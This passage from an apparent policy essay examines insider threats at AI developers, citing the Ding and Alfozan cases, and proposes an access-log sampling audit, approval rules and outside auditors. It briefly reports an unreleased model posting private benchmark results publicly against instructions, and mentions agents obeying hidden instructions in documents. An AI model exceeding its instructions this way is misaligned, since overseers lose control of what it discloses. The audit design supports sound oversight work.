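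Transformer also raises the possibility of an insider removing a model's safety filters. A log that covers only reading and copying would miss this, because it is a change to the system. The change might also look trivial, such as exempting one account from a filter.

Reading user data can cause severe harm. CNN's *Two former Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2019) reported allegations that two employees had used their access to gather private information on critics of the Saudi government and thousands of other users. A court found one of them guilty in 2022, and the other left the United States before prosecutors could charge him. A person's conversations with a chatbot could reveal much more than their Twitter account details.

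### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software that helps data-centre chips run AI work efficiently, and the job gave him access to confidential designs. According to the Justice Department's original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. He did this periodically from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The Justice Department put the total at more than 500 files in that indictment, and at more than 1,000 when it expanded the charges in 2025.

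According to the indictment, Google logged file transfers to online storage, along with badge scans, login addresses and the second step of each login. Automated tools and human analysts regularly assessed the badge and login data. But according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, converting the files to PDFs allegedly got them past the software meant to stop data leaving the network.

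If each of 1,000 files left one upload record, a 0.1% random sample of uploads would have had a 63% chance of including at least one of those records, and a 1% sample would almost certainly have included one. Recognizing a problem would have been harder, because a reviewer would have seen an engineer uploading a PDF of notes and would have had to open the PDF and check who owned the account.

Google did notice an upload in December 2023, when Ding sent more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he had uploaded them as evidence of his own work and had no plans to leave. He then signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. He didn't mention the earlier files, and Google apparently didn't look for them then. According to the trial evidence in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen files to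 his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did this after signing the statement.

Google searched his earlier network activity only after it learned, around 29 December, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It found the uploads about 19 months after the first one. If Google had read his whole upload history three weeks earlier, when he gave his excuse, it would probably have found them then, but a search limited to transfers to the second account would have missed them.

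A badge record at Google also falsely placed Ding at the office while he was in China. Surveillance footage showed another employee scanning his badge at the entrance. Google's system could raise an alert if someone logged in from one place and badged in at another, but the indictment does not mention whether it raised one for Ding.

*When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026), a law firm's commentary, is too generous in treating the case as a model of early detection and prompt reporting, since the uploads had gone unnoticed for so long. McConnell acknowledges that this kind of theft can continue for months without triggering an alarm. He also mentions a second indictment, *United States v. Ghandali*, over an alleged insider scheme involving Google, and says the company spotted and reported suspicious activity in that case too.

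In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because there wasn't enough evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, though MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

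NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison. The judge went above the standard range of zero to six months, but each trade-secret count carries a maximum of ten years. For anyone considering a similar theft, the deterrent is now much weaker than the maximum would suggest.

### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined in July 2025, of planting it. The recorder was a microcontroller that sells for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). The room had no camera when the recorder was planted. A camera added by early October allegedly filmed Alfozan checking behind the television,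 and the FBI arrested him on 9 October.

The criminal complaint also cites written requests to AI tools. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan asked an internal productivity tool where company leaders met, and that someone using a chatbot account associated with his wife asked how to capture audio and encrypt a memory card. NDTV reported on a filing alleging that he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. Prosecutors also cited access to a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs", according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays a report by Fortune.

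As far as the published accounts show, these requests became evidence only after someone had found the recorder. A reviewer who read them earlier might well have passed them, because employees have ordinary reasons to ask where a meeting is. Access logs couldn't have revealed the recorder, because talking in a room doesn't create an access record.

OpenAI said it used its own AI product to identify the employee, but it did not respond when the Los Angeles Times asked for more information, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the AI found something that ordinary searching would have missed.

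Most of the case against Alfozan is still unproven. He faces one charge, illegally intercepting oral communications, and has pleaded not guilty. The complaint does not allege spying, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, although prosecutors have said their investigation may lead to more serious charges.

In November prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Dozens were allegedly recorded at OpenAI throughout September, and he appeared to have uploaded some to Dropbox. OpenAI's investigators recovered no files from the recorder's memory card. UA.News reports that investigators think he installed the recorder on 28 September. If both dates are correct, most of the September recordings must have come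 from another device.

Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer's motion for release claimed that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" of this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC. The lawyer filed the motion before prosecutors described the audio files. On 24 November a judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer looked forward to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

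### What former OpenAI employees say

Former OpenAI employees told reporters that the recorder did not surprise them. In an account carried by NDTV, five people familiar with the company's practices said that staff had complained to its leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some were left thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

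They complained mainly that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred some thieves, but an AI agent can now search through it.

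OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the model weights nor critical details of its models. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the isolated environments in which researchers test models. OpenAI said it now does.

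Both accounts may be right about different periods, because the complaints go back years and OpenAI has since changed its practices. According to one of NDTV's sources, an executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. Moving that many people suggests that the controls were not yet adequate.

Wide access also makes misuse harder to recognise. When everyone is allowed to open every project, opening an unrelated one is no longer a warning sign by itself. Engineers often work on a local copy of a repository, so the central log may show one download but not which of the repository's thousands of files they read.

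OpenAI's records can also identify the wrong person. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. A log that recorded only the account name would have attributed the researchers' actions to the employees. OpenAI said it had since taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

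### Promises, practices and checks

Public statements about security mix plans with things a company already does. Neither is as strong as a practice that someone independent has tested.

| Claim | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is planning another "internal security sprint" | A promise |
| OpenAI regularly reviews the security of its internal tools | A practice, on the company's word |
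| OpenAI restricts access to its most sensitive work | A practice, with support from one of NDTV's sources |
| Google logs file transfers and has analysts assess activity | A practice that a criminal case tested in part |

The Google row has the best evidence, though it is mixed. The log contained what investigators needed, but the monitoring missed the uploads for months. One case can't show how often the monitoring works, and the indictment does not give the share of activity that Google's analysts read or how often they recognised misuse when they saw it.

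In May 2025 Anthropic also said that access to its model weights needed authorisation from two people, and that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Two-person approval prevents an insider from acting alone, and a speed limit gives the company time to notice someone copying a very large amount of data. Neither control would show how many people had looked at conversations or research notes they had no reason to open.

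After OpenAI found the recorder, it said it had "no indications" that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Outsiders can't judge how reassuring that is without knowing how likely the investigation was to find such access if it had happened.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that an engineer copied source code. If its investigation would detect such copying 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If the investigation would detect it only half the time, the chance falls only to about 5%. OpenAI's statement, as quoted by the Los Angeles Times, gave no detection rate and did not mention the internal search tool that prosecutors say Alfozan used.

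### RAND's security levels

Many recommendations about protecting models go back to a 2024 RAND report on securing model weights. The report defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each level should be likely to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
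| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND advised developers to keep all copies of the model weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access to the weights, and run a programme to detect insider threats. Google DeepMind has since used RAND's security levels to set the protection it recommends for models with certain dangerous capabilities.

The levels are useful for auditing because a company using them has to name the attacker it is preparing for. An organisation at level 2 may be quite secure against hackers and still have little protection against its own engineers. Placing insiders at level 3 can mislead, though, because a state may recruit an employee, and an insider with a foreign agency's help is much harder to stop than one who wants to keep a copy of his work.

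The levels also cover only model weights, which are one row of the inventory. Ding took chip designs and software specifications, not weights. A company could reach a high level for its weights while staff still read users' conversations unnoticed.

### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 was the only one in effect when Transformer reviewed them in the summer of 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect next year. Both laws require a developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of these models. SB 53 also requires the developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

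A developer must therefore address insiders, but the law doesn't set a standard for how. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that nothing in these laws requires safety practices to "meet any minimum bar for quality". A company could comply by describing a brief yearly check of the log. SB 53 also concerns catastrophic risks, so it probably wouldn't cover an employee who reads a former partner's chats.

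California requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. One adviser in the governor's emergency services office reviews the summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but companies opposed that and lawmakers dropped the requirement. New York's financial regulator will be able to issue more detailed rules, which could in theory specify what developers must report.

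Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require outside audits from January 2028. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is adequate. If the plan promises to review 1% of accesses to user conversations, an auditor could confirm that reviewers read 1%, but without such a figure the auditor would have no review rate to check. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their plans vague.

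The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but it names insiders among the threats that a company's security should address. That gives an auditor a reason to ask about insiders, though the company still decides how much of the log to read.

### When an AI agent makes the access

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing code or searching documents for an employee, can access systems far more often than the employee could. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each created one access record a minute, they would produce about 43 million a day, 24 times as many as Vanderbilt's hospital system logged on a working day. Reading 1% of a day's records at a minute each would take 900 reviewers working eight-hour days.

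The agents' records can also hide people's own misuse. Reviewers who read a sample of 1,000 from 100,000 records have a 63% chance of catching someone who misused their access 100 times. If the agents' 43 million records go into the same log and the reviewers still read 1,000, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Keeping people's and agents' records in separate logs would restore the 63% chance, but an insider could then snoop through an agent.

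Counting records becomes less informative too. One instruction from an employee can lead an agent to open 500 files, much as one batch search at the FBI could cover thousands of people. An insider could also divide a large theft among 100 agents so that none of them opens enough files to stand out.

It can be hard to tell who was responsible for an agent's actions. Suppose an agent working under an engineer's login opened a stranger's conversation. The engineer may have told it to, the agent may have gone beyond its instructions, or it may have followed instructions that somebody else hid in a document it read. If the log records only the engineer's name and the file, a reviewer can't tell which of these happened.

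An insider can exploit that uncertainty by blaming an agent, and a reviewer can't dismiss the excuse out of hand because it is sometimes true. Transformer describes an unreleased OpenAI model that posted its benchmark results publicly on GitHub despite instructions to keep them private. The Savannah police officer gave a similar excuse when she said her husband had used her login, but a reviewer can't check a claim about an agent by interviewing coworkers.

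Search tools that summarise documents add another gap. An employee might ask about a secret project and get a paragraph drawn from 40 files without opening any of them. If the log records only the files the employee opens, it will include none of the 40. If the tool can read files that the employee can't, the summary may also reveal information the employee isn't allowed to see.

Agents and search tools do give reviewers one advantage, because the employee has to write out the request. A saved request shows what the employee wanted to know, whereas an ordinary access record shows only that someone opened a file. But a careful insider will word the request innocently, for example by asking for a summary of all upcoming executive travel when he cares about one trip.

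## How should an AI developer design its sampling audit?

An AI developer has to decide which access records to review, how thoroughly to check them, and which accesses need permission in advance. The design below is for an imaginary company. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real developer would replace them with counts from its own log.

Staff at the company create 200,000 access records a month. Each record covers one thing a person did or asked an AI agent to do. A separate, linked log lists the files an agent opens while carrying out a request, so that these entries don't swamp the staff records. The company puts each record in one of three groups, by the most sensitive thing the person or agent reached.

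| Group | Records a month | Share reviewed | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to full model weights | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| Use of unsafeguarded models, and views of user conversations | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Routine reads of code, documents and results | 179,600 | 0.5% | 898 |

That makes 2,298 reviews. At ten minutes each, they take 383 hours, or enough work for two or three full-time people. Ten minutes should usually be enough to open the ticket or experiment plan behind an access and check that the access matches it. Selection within the second and third groups is random, and the company commits to its log before anyone draws the seed.

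### What the reviews would catch

Suppose the reviewers recognise half of the misuse they read. They read every access to the weights, so they have a 50% chance of catching a single misuse there. They read 5% of accesses to conversations and unsafeguarded models, so if an insider misuses these 20 times in a month, the chance of catching him that month is 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)^20, or about 40%. If he continues at that rate for six months, the chance rises to 95%. If he instead misuses access in the routine group 20 times a month, the chance is only about 5% in one month and 26% in six.

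These figures assume that reviewers have an independent chance of recognising misuse in each record they review. The table also shows the results if they recognise only a tenth of misuse, and if a false reason for access that fools them once fools them every time.

| Misuse | Recognition 0.5, fresh chance | Recognition 0.5, same verdict | Recognition 0.1, fresh chance | Recognition 0.1, same verdict |
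|---|---|---|---|---|
| One misuse of weights | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 in the middle group, one month | 40% | 32% | 10% | 6% |
| 20 a month in the middle group, six months | 95% | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| 20 in the routine group, one month | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 20 a month in the routine group, six months | 26% | 23% | 6% | 5% |

The 95% figure falls to 10% if the insider has a convincing enough explanation. Doubling the middle sample would take another 167 hours a month without raising the 10% figure. The company would do better to spend those hours asking ticket owners whether the work needed the access.

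Sampling routine records lets the company estimate misuse among 90% of its records and gives it a chance of catching someone like Linwei Ding. His reads of the chip designs he took from Google would probably count as routine for an engineer in his job. If he had left 1,000 records in this group, a 0.5% sample would have had a 92% chance of exposing him if reviewers had a 50% chance of recognizing each sampled record as misuse, and a 39% chance if they had a 10% chance. Moving the routine group's 898 reviews to the middle group would raise the one-month chance of detection there from 40% to 62%, but the company would lose both benefits.

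That would have taken about a year, though, so the company should also have software count what each person does. It could flag anyone who sends out far more data than colleagues in the same job, or who opens a dozen unrelated projects in a week. Counts like these exposed several of the police officers who gave false reasons. Investigating 40 flags a month at half an hour each would add 20 hours.

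### Which accesses need a second person's approval?

Even perfect reviewers would discover a theft of weights too late to stop it. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Reviewers who check once a month would find the copy about two weeks later on average, when the company could dismiss the thief and warn the authorities but couldn't recover the stolen copy.

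A second person should therefore approve an access in advance if the harm would be severe and hard to reverse. This covers:

- reading or copying full weights
- weakening the safeguards on a model that other people use
- switching off logging, or changing how long the company keeps records
- giving anyone the power to do these things

These requests are few enough for someone to read properly. Approving 400 accesses to weights a month, at five minutes each, takes about 33 hours. Approving all 20,000 records in the middle group would take nearly 1,700 hours a month, or ten full-time people, and I expect they would soon start approving requests without reading them.

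For most of the middle group, a manager in another team can approve a project once, and reviewers can sample the individual uses afterwards. Searches for a named person's conversations should each need approval beforehand, because the harm happens as soon as someone reads the conversations, and proper searches of this kind should be rare enough to make this practical.

The key server should refuse to release a key without approval. A written rule is weaker, as the FBI found when staff ran 49 searches without the required approval from a lawyer. The approver should come from another team and be assigned by rota, so that the insider can't pick a friend. The request should specify the model, the destination, the amount of data and an end time.

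An approver can believe a false reason as easily as a reviewer can, so some improper requests may still be approved. A limit on transfer speed, which Anthropic says it also uses, gives the company more time to catch an improper transfer. If the limit were 100 megabits a second, a terabyte would take 22 hours to copy.

Approval also makes the later review easier. If an engineer had permission to move one model to a test cluster but copied it somewhere else, the reviewer can see the mismatch without judging the engineer's reason for the copy. This doesn't help if the approved destination was part of the theft.

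The 400 records also leave out the servers that load weights automatically to answer users or continue training. An insider who could change the software on those servers might copy the weights without making a request, so changes to that software need two people as well.

### What each record should contain

| Field | Why reviewers need it |
|---|---|
| The person, confirmed by a physical security token | A shared or stolen password can put the wrong name in the log |
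| The agent, if there was one, with the person's request and the agent's other instructions | Reviewers can see whether the person asked for the access |
| The file, model version or conversation | "Opened the repository" is too vague to judge |
| The action, the amount of data and its destination | Reading a page and copying a model are very different |
| For a change, the setting before and after | A small edit can remove a safeguard |
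| The stated reason | Reviewers need a claim to test |
| The ticket, experiment or support request behind it, with its author and date | An insider may have written the ticket five minutes earlier |
| The approver, if there was one | Reviewers can compare the approval with what happened |
| The group and its chance of selection | The company needs these to estimate total misuse |

Every record of an agent's work should name the human responsible. It should also link to the documents the agent read, in case one contained hidden instructions. If an agent starts another agent, the second agent's records should name the same person.

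Existing standards cover some of this. SP 800-53, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the most widely used American catalogue of security controls. *Audit and Accountability*, a page from FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, reproduces its controls on logs. One requires "irrefutable" evidence that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed a given action. The wording suits AI agents well. FedRAMP's minimum list of actions covers adding, changing, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data. It doesn't name reading, so a developer should add it explicitly.

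Another NIST control, AU-6, requires organisations to review their logs for inappropriate or unusual activity, report the findings, and adjust the level of review when the risk changes. But each organisation decides how often to review, what counts as unusual, and who receives the reports, so a company could comply with a quick look once a year. The design here specifies monthly reviews, three groups with fixed sampling fractions, and reports to a board committee.

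A separate control requires systems to create the records. FedRAMP applies it to components where an audit capability is "deployed/available", which could leave out a tool that has no logging, such as the FBI's filter. A developer should instead keep sensitive data away from any tool that can't log its use.

CSF Tools' *03.03.05*, which reproduces a related NIST standard, requires organisations to compare audit records across different repositories. This supports checking a stated reason for access against a ticket system, but it doesn't require every reason to have a matching ticket, so the company has to make that rule itself.

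### Who may read the log

An older version of NIST's control catalogue, reproduced on the site STIG Viewer, also has a control for limiting what each person can do with audit records, such as reading, adding or deleting them. In this design, systems can add records and nobody can edit them. Reviewers can open the records in their sample and the related tickets. To read a person's full history, a reviewer has to write down what looked wrong and get a second reviewer's agreement.

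Managers shouldn't be able to browse their own staff's records. Employees should be able to see their own records, since they may be the first to notice that a colleague has used their account.

### Who should do the reviewing?

Reviewers shouldn't judge people they work for or alongside. An internal audit team can review most of the sample if it is separate from research, engineering and security. People outside that team should review the insiders with the most power over the audit.

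| Whose access | Who reviews it |
|---|---|
| Researchers, engineers and support staff | Internal audit |
| Security staff and log administrators | Internal audit, with an outside auditor rechecking part of the sample |
| Executives and board members | Outside auditor |
| Internal auditors | Outside auditor |

The cases of the police chief in Braselton and the sheriff in Jerome County show why a review should include the people at the top. Executives may also have assistants or agents who open files for them, so the outside auditor should get the records of that access too. According to Open Security Architecture, NIST's guidance already allows another authorised organisation to review a log when its owner can't.

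The company could also sample these powerful users more heavily. Suppose executives, security staff and auditors create 1,000 of the middle group's 20,000 records. Reviewing 25% of those records instead of 5% would add 200 reviews, or 33 hours of work, a month. If one of these insiders misused their access 20 times in a month, the chance of detecting them that month would rise from 40% to 93%, assuming reviewers have an independent 50% chance of recognising each misuse they review.

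Internal audit should report directly to an independent board committee, because reporting to the head of product would put it under pressure from people with launch dates to meet. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The board may not act on every warning, so the audit team also needs the right to take a serious finding to the outside auditor without asking permission.

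Someone also has to make sure that the company acts on the findings. *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, studied how the FBI checks its "assessments", early inquiries that agents can open without specific evidence of a crime. The Justice Department reviewed each FBI field office only about once every four years. The FBI had not permanently assigned responsibility for acting on the recommendations, and it did not share one office's findings with the others. Yet in 24 of the 56 offices reviewed from 2021 to 2024, staff had at least once used a method that was not allowed for tips without an assessment.

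The FBI relied heavily on staff to report their own errors between reviews. Over six years, it handled roughly a hundred thousand assessments and received about 160 reports of substantial breaches involving them. When Justice Department lawyers sampled 988 assessments and other tips, about 5% lacked a sufficient authorised purpose. The two figures are based on different definitions, but the FBI thinks self-reporting probably misses a lot. It also used those reports to help choose what to audit, so a subject that staff seldom reported could escape audit as well. An AI developer can encourage self-reporting, but it shouldn't rely on the reports to choose what to audit.

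### What should an outside auditor do?

The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 already provides for outside auditors. It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and has four layers: controls within the company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from both. That structure would suit an audit of insider access well, but the controls described in Business Standard's *US AI accord* mainly concern what models can do, including whether they break into systems. The accord also does not specify a common auditor or testing method.

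Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells these assessments and could gain business from stricter standards, but her point holds because two companies could both claim to meet the accord after very different audits. She also warns against hiring a firm to judge controls it helped design.

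OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will study model behaviour, training and monitoring, but doesn't list staff access among the subjects. The evaluators can receive unreleased models, source code and training data, which makes them insiders too, so the log should include their access. How much they will see is disputed. *Sicherheitsprüfung bei OpenAI* (2026), a German news item, reports that Apollo's head of research has hinted that OpenAI isn't granting "employee-like" access.

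Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a much more detailed proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with four levels of assurance. They want outsiders to audit the whole company, including its protection against theft by insiders, because a company can protect its public product well but its weights and code poorly. They consider an internal audit team too close to the company to provide credible assurance on its own.

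| Level | What the audit involves | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks on one AI system, relying heavily on what the company says | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months of work, with interviews and samples of some logs | Problems in systems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years of continuous access, with authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
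| 4 | Continuous checks, surprise inspections and tamper-evident logs throughout | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider level 4 infeasible today. A developer can already make its access log tamper-evident, though, because that is a much smaller job than securing records of everything its computers do.

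A level 2 audit would be a reasonable check on the design in this section. The auditor could draw the random seed, insert the test records, and re-review 200 of the sampled records without seeing the first verdicts. The auditor could also look for tools that don't log their use. If the company withheld a record without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits generally.

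The auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues therefore want research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them dependent on the company they audit. Meanwhile, they suggest limiting how much of an auditing firm's revenue can come from one client, requiring a waiting period before people move between the auditor and the company, and barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company. These rules may be hard to follow at first, because few people have the expertise and many of them already hold such shares.

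### What to publish

An AI developer should publish enough about its audit for readers to work out what it could have missed. If the developer publishes only the number of misuses it confirmed, readers can't tell whether that number is low because staff behave well or because nobody looked. Flock's early count of misuse cases had this problem.

Suppose reviewers recognised 30 of 60 test records and confirmed two misuses in the month, both in the middle group.

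| | Full weights | Middle group | Routine reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in the log | 400 | 20,000 | 179,600 |
| Records reviewed | 400 | 1,000 | 898 |
| Confirmed misuses | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Estimated total | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 95% upper limit | 4 | about 250 | about 1,200 |

Each confirmed misuse in the middle group counts as 20 cases, or as 40 after the company allows for the half that reviewers miss, so two confirmed cases give an estimate of 80. The upper limit is much higher because it is quite possible to find only two by chance when the true number is 250.

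Even these limits assume a recognition probability of exactly 0.5 and independent verdicts. With only 60 tests, that probability could plausibly be as low as 0.37, which would raise the routine limit to about 1,600. If the test records were easier to recognise than real misuse, the true limit could be far higher. The company should say how it wrote the tests and whether an outsider chose them.

The developer should also publish how many reads it couldn't match to a record, how long logging was down, and which systems have no log. A yearly table may be better for the public, because monthly numbers could identify an individual or be too erratic. The board and the outside auditor should get the full results each month.

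The company should keep some details of the audit private. If it revealed that reviewers recognised only 10% of false claims that an access was for debugging, insiders would know to use that excuse. The overall sampling fractions are safer to publish, as long as the selection stays unpredictable.

Publishing the number of confirmed misuse cases also makes a company that searches thoroughly seem worse than one that barely looks. Readers have to compare that number along with the recognition rates and the share reviewed. The companies in the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and a shared table like this would be a useful standard.

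### Is it worth the cost?

A large AI developer can afford both its own review and an outside audit. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 383 hours of review a month would cost about $460,000 a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 2 outside audit might cost $1 million or more, though it would cover much besides insiders.

Ordinary staff may spend more time on the audit than the reviewers do. If typing a reason took ten seconds, doing it for all 200,000 records would take staff about 556 hours a month. The company should fill in the reason for routine reads automatically from the project someone is working on, and ask people to type one only for the other 20,400 records, which would take about 57 hours. An automatic reason is weaker evidence, because it shows what the person was assigned to do, not why they opened that file.

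Desai worries that expensive assurance would shut out smaller developers. Review time falls with the number of records, so a company with a tenth as many could sample the same fractions in about 38 hours a month, with the same chance of catching an insider who misuses access 20 times. The outside auditor's fee probably wouldn't fall by as much, so small companies might share an auditor or have less frequent audits.

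### Staff privacy

The log would record what employees read, when they work, and what they ask internal AI tools, which might include questions about sick leave or a dispute with a manager. Staff who think a stranger will read every question may stop using the tools, or switch to private ones that the company can't log.

The company should leave personnel questions out of the audit sample and ban managers from using the log to judge performance. It can also replace names with codes until a reviewer finds something wrong. Codes only partly protect people's identities, because a reviewer needs to know someone's job to judge whether an access was appropriate, and only one person may hold that job.

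The company should tell staff exactly what it logs and who can see the logs. It will also have to follow employment and privacy laws, which differ between countries. Employees who object to this monitoring may have little real choice about accepting it.

### Could the company use the log against whistleblowers?

An executive could use an access log to find out who gave a document to a journalist or regulator, or to punish a critic for an unrelated procedural error. Nearly everyone makes such errors, so a manager who searches one person's history for long enough will probably find a few.

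The policy should say that opening or keeping evidence for a lawful report to a regulator, the board or an outside auditor is not misuse. It shouldn't protect someone who copies model weights, even if they say they are whistleblowing, because a regulator can investigate a complaint without the reporter taking a copy of the model. Some cases will be harder to judge, such as an employee who copies a whole folder because she doesn't know which document matters.

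Searching a named person's history should require a written suspicion of misuse and approval from someone outside that person's management. The outside auditor should review all such searches, and could check whether the company searches employees who have raised concerns more often than other staff. Suppose 2% of employees have raised concerns, and the company searches 40 employees' histories in a year. If it chose people without regard to their complaints, the chance that five or more of the 40 had raised concerns would be only about 0.1%.

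That result would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove retaliation. People who raise safety concerns may work with more sensitive material than their colleagues, and reviewers may have better reasons to check them. The auditor would also need a confidential list of people who had complained, and that list would itself be dangerous if the wrong people obtained it.

An executive determined to identify a whistleblower may not need the access log, because e-mail, badge records and a colleague's gossip can also reveal who it was. People therefore need a way to contact the outside auditor from a personal device. Brundage and colleagues recommend such protected channels, and even rewards, to help auditors learn what a company has withheld. The insider audit needs them too, because the staff who use a tool that leaves no record are the people most likely to know about it.
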